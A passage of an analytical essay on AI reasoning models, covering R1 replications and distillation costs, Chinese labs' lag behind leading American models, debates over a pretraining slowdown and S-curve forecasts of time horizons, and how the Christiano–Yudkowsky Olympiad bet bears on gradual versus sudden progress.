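| More than 10,000 updates of reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 55.0% |
| Distillation from R1 | 72.6% | 62.1% |

Distillation was also cheap. The examples contain about 4.3 billion tokens, and DeepSeek trained on them two or three times. Training the 32-billion-parameter model this way would cost roughly $3,000 to $9,000, given the range of chip efficiencies that Denain and Wu assume. Somebody has to train the stronger model first, though, so distillation can spread an advance but can't produce the next one.

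The Qwen team at Alibaba released the earliest of the well-known replications, QwQ-32B-Preview, in November 2024, 11 weeks after o1-preview. It scored 50.0% on the AIME in DeepSeek's tests. Qwen did not disclose how it trained the preview, so the model can't be assigned to either route. Qwen released a finished version in March 2025 and reported an AIME score of about 79%, close to that of R1, a far larger model.

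Four other projects also trained models this way. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published Kimi k1.5 on the same day as R1, and *Reinforcement Learning Heats Up* reports that it was also trained with reinforcement learning. TinyZero, by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, applied R1-Zero's method to an arithmetic game. Open-Reasoner-Zero, led by the Chinese company StepFun, and DAPO, from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, both started from Qwen2.5-32B, the base model in DeepSeek's comparison. Both projects published their code and data.

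Three projects copied the outputs of existing reasoning models. Sky-T1, also from Berkeley, used solutions written by QwQ-32B-Preview. s1, led by researchers at Stanford, used solutions from a Google reasoning model. Open-R1, run by the AI company Hugging Face, set out to rebuild all of R1's training in public, but its best-known early result was a large set of R1's solutions for others to train on.

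| Project | Route | Data | Reported cost | AIME 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi k1.5 | Repeated training | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | 77.5% |
| TinyZero | Repeated training | Arithmetic puzzles | Under $30 | Not tested |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Repeated training | Over 100,000 problems | A tenth of DeepSeek's updates | 48% |
| DAPO | Repeated training | 17,000 problems | Half of DeepSeek's updates | 50% |
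| Sky-T1 | Copied outputs | 17,000 solutions | About $450 | 43% |
| s1 | Copied outputs | 1,000 solutions | About 7 chip-hours | 57% |
| Open-R1 | Copied outputs | Solutions to 220,000 problems | Undisclosed | Near DeepSeek's own 7-billion-parameter distilled model |

The very low prices of TinyZero, Sky-T1 and s1 don't show that anyone could build something like o1 for a few hundred dollars. TinyZero's $30 paid to train a model with 3 billion parameters to solve one kind of puzzle. The prices for Sky-T1 and s1 cover only the last step of training. Alibaba had already paid to develop the model they started from, and Alibaba or Google had paid to develop the model they imitated.

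DAPO is the best evidence on how much of its method DeepSeek's paper disclosed. When the DAPO team first ran GRPO (the reinforcement learning algorithm behind R1) in its standard form, the model reached about 30% on the AIME, against 47% for DeepSeek's version. The team needed several changes to reach 50%. One was to discard problems on which every answer was right or every answer was wrong, since the model learns nothing from them. The published method was enough to start with, but skilled people still needed about two months to work out the rest.

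### Inflated gains

Many later projects reported large gains from small changes to this training, but some did not hold up. Each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so one extra correct answer raises a score by 3.3 percentage points. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert et al., 2025) retested a number of models under the same conditions and found that many gains from reinforcement learning shrank or disappeared, while gains from distillation were more reliable. Another group found that several papers had reported scores that were too low for their starting models, which made the improvements look larger than they were.

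Gains from training with rewards can also depend on the choice of base model. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with randomly assigned rewards. Its score on a set of MATH problems rose by about 21 points, compared with 29 points when the rewards depended on correct answers. Random rewards can't teach a model which answers are right, so the training probably made the model use habits it already had, such as working through problems in computer code. Random rewards did little for models from other families.

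Most of the cheap replications used Qwen models, so part of their success came from Alibaba's pretraining. The method had therefore been shown to work less widely than the number of successful small replications suggests, although the results from R1 and Kimi k1.5 still stand because those models have different base models and did well on many tests. The replications' reliance on Qwen is also further evidence that reasoning training often brings out ability that is already present.

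### How long did the lead last?

R1 was the first open-weight model to pass o1-preview on the ECI, Epoch AI's combined scale of model capability, scoring 139.7 to o1-preview's 135.8. It did so 130 days after o1-preview's release. On the same scale, it took about 16 months for an open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, to pass the March 2023 version of GPT-4.

The scores are too uncertain for a precise comparison. An open-weight model would have passed GPT-4 after 13 months if GPT-4's true score were at the bottom of its 90% interval (120.8 to 130.1), and after 21 months if it were at the top. The intervals for R1 (137.3 to 140.8) and o1-preview (132.2 to 139.3) overlap, so R1's lead is likely but not certain.

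It's also doubtful that reasoning models were unusually easy to copy, because other laboratories were already catching up before reasoning models appeared. Llama 3.1-405B matched GPT-4o 71 days after GPT-4o's release. The best scores had risen slowly after GPT-4, which gave other laboratories time to catch up. By September 2024, several companies had the base models they needed to follow OpenAI quickly.

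R1 did not fully match the finished o1 on this scale either. The two models looked about equal on the tests DeepSeek reported, but o1's ECI score of 142.7 was three points higher than R1's, and the intervals around the two scores don't quite overlap. The table shows how long Chinese companies took to pass several leading American models. It includes only models that Epoch AI has scored and uses Epoch AI's release dates.

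| Model to pass | ECI | First Chinese model above it | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1-preview | 135.8 | DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | 130 days |
| o1 | 142.7 | Qwen3-235B Thinking, July 2025 | 220 days |
| o3 | 147.1 | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | 286 days |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | GLM-5.1, April 2026 | 243 days |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | Qwen3.7-Max, May 2026 | 182 days |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 217 days |

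R1 was the fastest of these. The lag then roughly doubled and has since stayed between six and nine and a half months. A difference of a point or two in any score could change these figures by months, but they are not evidence that the leaders lost their advantage after R1.

In mid-August 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 had the highest score of any Chinese model, 157.3, compared with 162.5 for Claude Fable 5. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, that gap equals about four and a half months of progress. GPT-6 Astra's score of 166 in September widened it to more than seven months, unless a Chinese company has released a stronger model since. The measured gap depends on who released a model most recently, so "roughly half a year" is about as precise an estimate as the data allow.

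### Does fast copying favour the continuity view?

People who expect gradual progress can argue that a real breakthrough should have put its inventor far ahead. OpenAI's lead over R1 lasted about four months, and several companies soon had similar models. This fits Christiano's picture of competition, in which many developers are close together and none is in control.

How quickly rivals can copy an advance doesn't tell us how big the advance was. If a company's new method produced ten years of progress overnight and its rivals all repeated it a week later, nobody would gain a lasting lead, but the best available capability would still have jumped ten years ahead of its trend. The atomic bomb is one of Yudkowsky's favourite examples of a sudden advance, and the Soviet Union testing its own four years after the United States doesn't make the first one any less sudden. The size of the jump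 in reasoning models has to be measured by comparing o1-preview and o1 with earlier trends, and that comparison doesn't depend on when R1 came out.

A short lead also stops being harmless if progress speeds up. At 14 ECI points a year, a 130-day lead is worth 5 points. If progress were ten times faster, the same lead would be worth 50 points, more than the whole gain from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Fable 5. Measuring the lag from public release also leaves out the time a company uses a method privately. OpenAI put o1-preview on sale and published charts showing that the approach worked, but a company that kept its next discovery secret would give rivals much less to go on.

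Near-simultaneous invention would be better evidence of gradual progress than copying, and R1 was partly an independent invention. DeepSeek had published GRPO months before o1-preview, and Epoch AI says DeepSeek developed most of R1's ingredients gradually during 2024. Moonshot had a comparable model ready the day R1 came out. If several groups were about to make the discovery anyway, it didn't depend on one rare insight. But these models all came out after OpenAI had shown that the idea was worth pursuing, so we can't know how long the other laboratories would have taken without OpenAI's example.

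The low cost of the reasoning stage can also support the opposite conclusion. R1-Zero went from solving about a sixth of AIME problems to more than three-quarters in a little over eight days, for 4% of what the base model had cost. If existing models have other abilities that a cheap training method could bring out, then whoever finds the method could produce a large gain with little warning, and everyone else with a good base model could soon do the same. Fast copying would then make a sudden advance harder to manage, because the extra training would barely count toward rules that apply only above a certain amount of training compute, and nobody could withdraw open-weight models that people had already downloaded.

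How worrying this is depends on how long base models had been good enough for the method to work. DeepSeek's failures with small models suggest that they had only recently become so, at least among those that anyone could download. If so, the models improved gradually and developers applied the method fairly soon after it became workable. But OpenAI had much stronger models in 2023 than DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter one, and no one has published a test of R1-Zero's method on a leading base model from that year. If such a model would have improved as much as DeepSeek-V3-Base did, then developers in one of the world's most competitive industries left a large, cheap gain unused for more than a year.

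This gain was cheap only at first. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* estimated that if developers kept increasing reasoning training tenfold every few months, as OpenAI apparently did between o1 and o3, this training would use as much compute as the largest training runs within perhaps a year. A laboratory repeating a current leading model's training to match it would therefore have to spend far more than DeepSeek did in January 2025, though distillation may reduce the cost.

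## Did reasoning models arrive because pretraining was slowing down?

After September 2024, companies put their effort into reasoning training instead of larger pretraining runs. This partly supports the popular account that bigger pretraining runs were bringing smaller gains by 2024 and that reasoning models arrived just in time to keep AI progress going. But OpenAI and Google had been working on reasoning since 2021 or 2022, before GPT-4 came out, and the evidence that pretraining stopped working is fairly weak.

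If the popular account is right, recent progress was smooth partly because of luck, and a two-year delay in reasoning models would have stalled progress for two years.

### How several S-curves can make a steady trend

The progress of a single technology often follows an S-curve, but total progress can still be steady if a new technology takes off as the old one fades. In this invented example, three methods each add 8 points to a capability score:

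| Year | Gain from A | Gain from B | Gain from C | Total gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Someone who saw only the last column would expect gains of 4 points a year to continue, and would be right as long as new methods kept arriving on schedule. If method B came a year late, the yearly gains would be 4, 3, 2, 4, 6 and 5. Progress would slow to 2 points a year and then rise to 6, but the total after six years would still be 24 points.

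The record score on the ECI followed a similar path at first, barely rising in the year after GPT-4 and then rising quickly. But a catch-up should end once scores return to their earlier trend, and the faster pace has now lasted about two years and taken scores far above that trend. The overall pace roughly doubled, but it would have stayed about the same if reasoning models had only made up for slower pretraining progress.

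### Signs of a slowdown

Pretraining can slow down in two ways. Each tenfold increase in compute may bring a smaller improvement, or developers may take longer to make the next tenfold increase. News coverage in late 2024 was mostly about the first. In November, The Information reported that OpenAI's next big model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Headlines announced the death of scaling, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* In December, Ilya Sutskever, by then a co-founder of a rival start-up, told the NeurIPS machine-learning conference that pretraining in its current form would end, because computing power keeps growing while there is only one internet to learn from.

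All of this came after the release of o1-preview. But OpenAI would have seen its own disappointing results before reporters did, so the order of public events doesn't establish whether a slowdown in pretraining led to reasoning models.

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and many people found it disappointing. It cost 15 times as much as GPT-4o per input token and 10 times as much per output token, according to *GPT 4.5*, a page of technical notes on the model. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI considered it worse at coding than Anthropic's much smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet (the October 2024 version). He called this "a big disaster" from OpenAI's point of view.

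A model can disappoint its developer and still score as well as expected for its pretraining compute. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* tested this with the eight text-only Llama 3 models that Meta released within eight months in 2024. They range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and probably differ little in training methods, so they give a rough curve of how scores rise with pretraining compute. GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4, and its scores were on or above that curve.

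That test is lenient because the Llama curve holds training methods nearly fixed, while OpenAI had about two years to improve its methods between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. Those improvements should have lifted GPT-4.5 well above a curve that accounts only for compute. If it landed just slightly above, either the methods had improved less than usual or the extra compute had helped less than before. The result does show that pretraining gains had not stopped, since the larger model was clearly better.

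Then came GPT-5, the first numbered GPT model that probably used less training compute than its predecessor. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to the price of the alternative. Until 2024, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Reasoning training then let developers cut pretraining compute about tenfold without losing performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of old-style post-training performs about as well as one with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the new kind:

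(200 + 2) ÷ (20 + 2) ≈ 9 times cheaper

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI didn't apply the new training to GPT-4.5 because running a larger model through practice problems takes more time and compute, and good problems take time to collect. OpenAI was also under pressure from Anthropic's lead in coding and from customers who had been waiting for a "GPT-5" since 2023.

On this account, reasoning training partly caused the slowdown in pretraining, because it gave companies a reason to put off bigger runs. OpenAI's spending on research compute still rose, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, with more of it going to experiments.

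Compute for the largest pretraining runs was already growing slowly before o1. Epoch AI notes that most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. The largest training runs had been growing about fivefold a year, and at that rate a leading model would have used about 56 times as much (5^2.5) by the end of that period. So reasoning training can't be the only reason for the slowdown.

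### Had the data centres simply not arrived?

The rival explanation is that nobody had enough chips for the next big step. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that Transformer cites, believes OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. The later H100 is about three times as good, so a run of the same length with 100 times the compute would need:

25,000 × 100 ÷ 3 ≈ 830,000 chips

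You estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, and it needed many of those to serve users and run experiments. Even a smaller run of 10²⁷ operations, the size GPT-5 would have been if it had followed the old pattern, would have used around half of them for three months. Few companies also had enough chips in one place. OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, said that training GPT-4.5 had already required more than one cluster of chips, which meant changing how the company ran its training.

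The old pace was also unusually demanding. Releasing a model 100 times larger every two years requires computing capacity to grow tenfold each year, which You considers unrealistic. Releasing one every three years would require capacity to grow about 4.6 times each year (the cube root of 100), which he thinks might be possible.

People inside the laboratories mostly agreed with this explanation. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, wrote in 2025 that pretraining was on hold until the easy gains from reasoning ran out. In November 2025 Oriol Vinyals, a leader of Google's Gemini project, said the step from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 3 was as big as any the team had seen, and credited better pretraining and post-training. Meta's tenfold saving in pretraining compute for Muse Spark, reported in 2026, also supports the explanation. These companies have an interest in saying their investments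 will pay off, and better methods aren't the same as better returns to scale, but Google and Meta were describing models they had already built.

xAI's Grok 4 is a counterexample of sorts. Transformer reports that xAI pretrained it on more data than any other model to date, yet it wasn't markedly better than smaller rivals. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University thinks xAI tried to make up for weaker algorithms with money. If so, Grok 4 tells us little about what a company with the best methods would get from the same compute.

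The evidence that companies lacked computing capacity is stronger than the evidence that returns to pretraining were falling, mostly because the chip counts are fairly concrete. A training run of 10²⁷ operations by a company with good methods would be a clean test, but You did not expect one until 2027.

### A model with two S-curves

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, turned the story of fading pretraining and rising reasoning into an equation. They used METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. Their formula multiplies a base ability by a reasoning factor:

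h = γ₁ × b × (1 + γ₂ × r)

Here h is the time horizon. Base ability b and reasoning ability r each follow an S-curve over time:

b = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(δ₁ × date + δ₂))) and r = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(θ₁ × date + θ₂)))

For a model without reasoning, r counts as zero. The six Greek-letter constants come from fitting the data. The factors multiply because reasoning training needs a strong base model and makes that model much more useful.

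Each S-curve has a turning point, where it reaches half its ceiling and its growth starts to slow. The fit puts the turning point for base ability at 21 November 2024, ten weeks after o1-preview's release, and the one for reasoning at 6 June 2026. Ge and colleagues conclude that progress will level off unless someone makes another breakthrough as big as reasoning. They also fitted a single S-curve to the horizons, and its turning point was 6 June 2025, before they wrote the paper.

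They compared the curves by average squared error. The last column takes the square root, which gives a typical error in minutes.

| Curve | Average squared error | Typical error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One plain S-curve | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Two factors, both S-curves | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Two factors, both flexible curves | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Two factors, both exponentials | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

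The ranking is less informative than it looks because it partly compares fitting methods. The two-factor exponential approaches METR's exponential as γ₂ approaches zero, so the best two-factor version can't be worse than METR's curve. The fitted version scored eight times worse because Ge and colleagues fitted the two-factor curves to models' chances of success on individual tasks, while METR's curve was fitted to the logarithm of the horizons. Measuring errors in minutes also gives nearly all the weight to the latest models, since GPT-2's horizon was a few seconds and no curve could miss it by much. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that they tested every curve on the same data they had fitted it to.

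A bigger weakness is that six constants are used to describe 15 models, only seven of which are reasoning models. The last model without reasoning in the data is Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024, a month before base ability supposedly reached its turning point. After that date the data contain only reasoning models, for which we see only the product of the two factors. Stronger base models with weaker reasoning would produce the same horizons. The turning point for reasoning is more than six months after the last data point. So the data don't directly show either slowdown.

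According to METR, a general reason to distrust such fits is that the left side of an S-curve looks just like an exponential. At about a twentieth of its ceiling, an S-curve differs from a pure exponential by only 5%. METR's horizon estimates are far less precise than that, so they can't distinguish a ceiling 20 times higher than today's level from no ceiling.

Ge and colleagues also prove a theorem about k S-curves multiplied together, with turning points spaced evenly in time. Before the first turning point, the product grows exponentially at rate k. Between the first and the last, it is roughly:

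exp(−(α ÷ 2) × (k − x ÷ α)²)

where x is time and α is the spacing. The growth rate of this expression is k − x ÷ α, so it falls steadily as each curve levels off. In this simplified version the percentage growth rate can only go down, which means it can't reproduce the speed-up of 2024. The fitted formula can, because the "1 +" lets reasoning contribute almost nothing at first and a lot later.

### What happened to the forecasts

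The plain S-curve gives the most precise prediction. Its ceiling is twice its height at the turning point in June 2025. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's horizons around then as 1 hour 32 minutes for o3 and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4, so the ceiling is between about 3 hours and 3 hours 40 minutes.

METR had already estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, a model missing from the paper's data, though the interval was wide enough to include the ceiling. Eleven days after the paper's date, METR added Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives that model's horizon as about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is entirely above the ceiling.

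The two-factor model lasted longer. Ge and colleagues say it matches METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens. They don't state its ceiling in hours, but the dates allow a rough estimate. If GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes had kept doubling every seven months, it would have reached about 5.6 hours by early July. Reasoning would by then be making about half its maximum contribution, so it could at most double the horizon after that. The base model would add a little more, which puts the ceiling at about 12 hours, perhaps 13.

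In November 2026 METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by then GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons were still doubling every 3.6 months. If a work week is 40 hours, that is about three times the two-factor ceiling and well above Cotra's median forecast from January of 24 hours by the end of the year.

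The new figure is uncertain because METR mostly estimated how long its longest tasks take people instead of timing them. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in human times as large as the usual spread between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3. That would lower the 40-hour figure to 17 hours, still above the ceiling. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

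Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 of METR's tasks and found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than shorter ones. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best horizon rose from under 10 minutes to about 30 between November 2023 and October 2024, so some of that year's apparent speed-up came from crossing this easier range. Later growth was beyond that range, so if anything the raw chart makes progress since o1 look too slow compared with the year before, rather than hiding a slowdown.

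The plateau may be easier to find outside METR's tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used internal data from OpenAI and Google on the work their staff give to AI. Faisal reports that the horizons at an 80% success rate were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, while extrapolations from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times higher, respectively. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. The models' progress on messy work may therefore be closer to the two-factor model's pessimistic forecast, though this doesn't vindicate that model, which was about METR's measure.

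Anyone defending the model would have to name a breakthrough as big as reasoning that arrived between late 2025 and autumn 2026. Without that requirement, no result could count against the model, because any continued growth could be attributed to another S-curve. Ge and colleagues' general point, that a straight trend line contains a hidden assumption about future inventions, still stands. Their stated aim was to show how fragile the forecasts are, not to make a rigorous one.

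### Was the acceleration bound to be temporary?

Another argument for a slowdown is that reasoning training was cheap to multiply only while it was a small part of the training budget. Ord's *How well does RL scale?* estimates that it cost around 1% as much as the base model for the first reasoning models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that spending $1 million on reasoning training instead of $0.1 million was enough for huge gains. He called this a "crossover point" that would pass as companies raised spending to hundreds of millions.

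In 2025 You worked through the numbers for Epoch AI. OpenAI had said that o3 used ten times as much training compute as o1, almost certainly meaning reasoning training, and o3 followed o1 by about four months. At that pace reasoning compute grows 1,000-fold a year, while total training compute grows about fourfold. If reasoning starts at a fraction f of the total, it catches up after:

years = log₁₀(1 ÷ f) ÷ (log₁₀(1,000) − log₁₀(4)) = log₁₀(1 ÷ f) ÷ 2.4

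That takes ten months starting from 1%, or 15 months starting from 0.1%. After that, reasoning compute can grow only as fast as everything else, so its growth slows from three tenfold increases a year to 0.6. If each tenfold increase brings the same gain, reasoning compute's yearly contribution to progress falls by 80%.

Josh You expected the growth rates of reasoning training compute and total training compute to converge by 2026, and thought progress might then slow. It was hard to estimate how much compute o1's reasoning training had used. Reinforcement learning took less than 1% as much compute as training the base model for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra, and less than 0.01% for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, but both models had first been trained on other reasoning models' answers, so these figures are weak evidence about o1. You also warned that companies might run out of suitable training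 problems, or that most of the progress so far might have come from better data and algorithms, in which case it could continue after compute growth slowed.

*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, calculated the lasting effect of a temporary acceleration. If horizons double every 3.5 months instead of every seven for two years, they double about 6.9 times instead of 3.4, which leaves them about ten times longer than on the old trend. That gain would take another two years at the old rate, so the temporary acceleration puts progress two years ahead of the old trend, with the gain spread over two years. The post expected the slowdown in 2026 or 2027. One commenter thought it had already begun, because the horizons at which models succeed 80% of the time seemed to be growing at their old rate again after o3.

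The compute part of the forecast looks reasonable. If Ord is right that xAI used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining on Grok 4, xAI reached convergence in July 2025. In September 2025, Epoch AI wrote that post-training couldn't keep growing at its current rate for much more than a year. Other companies haven't published enough to check. But the slowdown hasn't appeared. The ECI was still on its faster trend in September 2026, and METR's doubling time in November was about as short as it had been at the start of the year.

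One reason may be that scaling up reinforcement learning contributed less to the acceleration than people assumed. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had thought it might bring eight-hour horizons by August 2025. GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes. Greenblatt put the doubling time at 135 days that year, compared with about 210 historically, and noted that large increases in reinforcement learning had produced no very large jumps. If those increases added only modestly to the pace, ending them would slow it only modestly. The evidence is weak either way, and Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) calls the data on scaling reinforcement learning thin.

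A newer source of progress may also have taken over from reasoning training. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR estimated that progress on Anthropic's benchmark index had become 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, and that AI probably drove much of the increase. METR found no decisive evidence on the cause, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. If METR is right, gains from reasoning training could be fading on schedule while AI-assisted research takes over, much as method C takes over from B in the invented example.

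### Luck, or effort that follows the returns?

Suppose nobody had got reasoning training to work in 2024. Would progress have stalled, or would the money and talent have found something else? The two possibilities predict different things:

| Evidence | If the timing was luck | If effort follows returns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spending | Moves only after a discovery has succeeded | Starts moving as the old method weakens |
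| Number of discoverers | Usually one, with others copying | Several at about the same time |
| Gaps between methods | Very uneven, with some long stalls | Mostly short |

Companies began working on several methods early. OpenAI's research on verifiers dates from 2021, when nobody needed a replacement for pretraining. That is evidence against the simple explanation that a slowdown sent researchers looking for a new idea, but it fits a broader one in which rich companies always have several ideas in development. Companies shifted large amounts of compute only after o1 had shown that the method worked, which looks more like luck followed by a quick response. DeepSeek and Moonshot had comparable models within about four months, but they had OpenAI's example to follow. The flat year after GPT-4 shows that a new method doesn't always arrive as soon as it would be useful, although GPT-4's unusual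 strength exaggerates that gap.

A third possibility is that reasoning models depended on pretraining going well. DeepSeek's method helped its small base models little and its large one a lot. If reasoning training works only once base models are good enough, its arrival soon after GPT-4 was neither luck nor a response to a pretraining slowdown. The missing test of R1-Zero's recipe on older leading base models would help check this. If only the newest of them improved sharply, the method arrived as early as it could have. Internal records of when companies moved staff and chips to reasoning would also help, but no company has published them.

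The continuity view is strongest if research effort reliably goes where returns are highest. Forecasters can then extend the trend without knowing which method comes next, as Christiano's argument from competition suggests. If luck played a large part, the trend is less dependable, since progress could stall for several years for lack of an invention or jump if two came at once. If reasoning had to wait for good enough base models, its timing was predictable in principle, but only to someone who knew how good the models had to be, and forecasters in 2023 had no way to measure that.

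A single shift from pretraining to reasoning can't show how reliably new methods take over when old ones slow down. If the gains from reasoning training clearly shrink, a long stall would suggest that the 2024 shift was lucky, while a quick move to larger pretraining runs or a newer method would make luck a less likely explanation.

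## How did believers in gradual and in sudden progress read the results?

Most people on both sides decided what reasoning models meant only after seeing them. But in late 2021, almost three years before o1-preview, Christiano and Yudkowsky gave different probabilities that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. An AI did win gold by then, so we can use their probabilities to calculate how far the result should move someone who was undecided between them.

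### The terms of the Olympiad bet

Christiano set out the terms of the bet in February 2022, in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at any of the four Olympiads from 2022 to 2025, under the contest's time limits. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, usually the sixth.

Lower medals didn't count. Christiano thought a bronze or silver had perhaps a 20% chance and said that neither would change his mind. So the 2024 result, when Google's AlphaProof solved four of the six problems, settled nothing. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* treats it as the baseline for 2025. A gold would have several effects:

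- Christiano's probability of a hard takeoff, in which AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful very quickly, might rise from 30% to 50%.
- His probability of transformative AI by 2040 might rise from 25% to 40%.
- Yudkowsky would earn one bit of credit as a forecaster.
- Christiano would take Yudkowsky's view that the future is hard to predict somewhat more seriously.

Christiano promised the first change because a gold would suggest that AI progress depends more on engineering effort and on what people choose to work on than on slow, smooth scaling. He promised a smaller change in the same direction if an AI won gold in only some of the years and couldn't solve the hardest problems. The results fit this second case, since the models from OpenAI and Google won gold in one year out of four and both failed on the sixth problem.

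Before the 2025 contest, a comment on the prediction market Manifold, apparently by Christiano, simplified his conditions for conceding. According to the page for the market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, he would concede if there was a credible public announcement that an AI built before 15 July 2025 had fully solved enough problems for a gold. The market later resolved to yes, and a reader of Christiano's post reported that he had confirmed the result.

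### How much is one bit?

The bet's evidence comes from the ratio of the two forecasts:

bits = log₂(Yudkowsky's probability ÷ Christiano's probability)

An AI won gold: log₂(16% ÷ 8%) = log₂(2) = 1 bit for Yudkowsky

No AI won gold: log₂(84% ÷ 92%) ≈ −0.13, or about an eighth of a bit for Christiano

Someone who had trusted the two men equally should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one, giving his picture a 67% chance. Someone who had given it a 20% chance (odds of one to four) should now give it 33% (one to two). If no AI had won, the person who trusted them equally would have moved only to 52% in Christiano's favour, because both men had expected that outcome.

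The same arithmetic applies to Christiano's forecast about takeoff. Going from 30% to 50% changes the odds from 3:7 to 1:1, a factor of about 2.3. In effect, Christiano thought an AI had about a 13% chance of winning gold if a hard takeoff was coming and about a 6% chance if it wasn't. He never said how much smaller the change would be if the hardest problem stayed unsolved, so his terms don't give a final figure.

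Even a one-bit update, or a doubling, may be too large. Christiano at first wrote that a win should double Yudkowsky's weight as an expert, but he withdrew this because neither of them had thought about the question carefully. One reader suggested a factor of 1.05 instead.

Other people had also made better forecasts than either of them. Soon after the post appeared, one trader pushed the Manifold price down from 58% to 40%. A forecast of 40% would have scored 1.3 bits better than Yudkowsky's and 2.3 bits better than Christiano's. Another reader thought most people in deep learning would put the probability above 16%. Christiano said he was uneasy about holding a more unusual view than Yudkowsky. So the gold-medal result is better evidence that Christiano underestimated AI's prospects in mathematics than that Yudkowsky's theory of AI is right.

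### Did the bet test abruptness at all?

Christiano's post lists several limits on what the bet could test. He and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods for proving theorems, so the result was little evidence about the nature of intelligence. There was almost no earlier trend to extrapolate. Few people had been working on AI for theorem proving, so a surprise there would not contradict his claim that progress is continuous in fields where many people work. Theorem proving also had little economic value, so the bet didn't test his claim that people invest heavily in valuable uses of AI early on.

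These limits are serious because they cover most of what the two men disagreed about. The bet was about a date, so Yudkowsky would win if steep but smooth improvement reached gold in 2025 and lose if a sudden leap from nothing reached it in 2027. Published results went from four problems solved by a specialised system in 2024 to five solved by general models in 2025, which is not much of a leap. When the market resolved, one reader wrote that they had lost track of which ideas had produced the disagreement.

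A medal is also a noisy measure. In the 2022 discussion, a recent jury member of the Romanian Master of Mathematics, a similar contest, thought that software built for the purpose might have scored 35 points on the five easiest problems of the 2015 Olympiad without being remotely able to solve the sixth. OpenAI's model later got the same score by solving five of six problems. Christiano had made a related point, that an AI had four chances at the contest and needed suitable problems in only one year. Epoch AI's later analysis of the 2025 problems supports the suspicion that luck played a part.

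The jury member and Christiano both expected a win to come from specialised tools, such as programs that turn geometry into algebra. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) reports that OpenAI said it had used general techniques and had not built its model for the Olympiad. This makes the result more impressive but complicates Christiano's reason for raising his estimate of a hard takeoff. He had thought a gold would be a sign that a focused engineering effort could move faster than general progress in machine learning. Instead, general progress produced the medal, though through a new kind of training as well as pretraining.

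By 2025, mathematics was also no longer neglected, since companies were training reasoning models heavily on it. On Christiano's view, heavy investment should bring rapid improvement, so he could reasonably attribute his error about the timing to misjudging where companies would invest.

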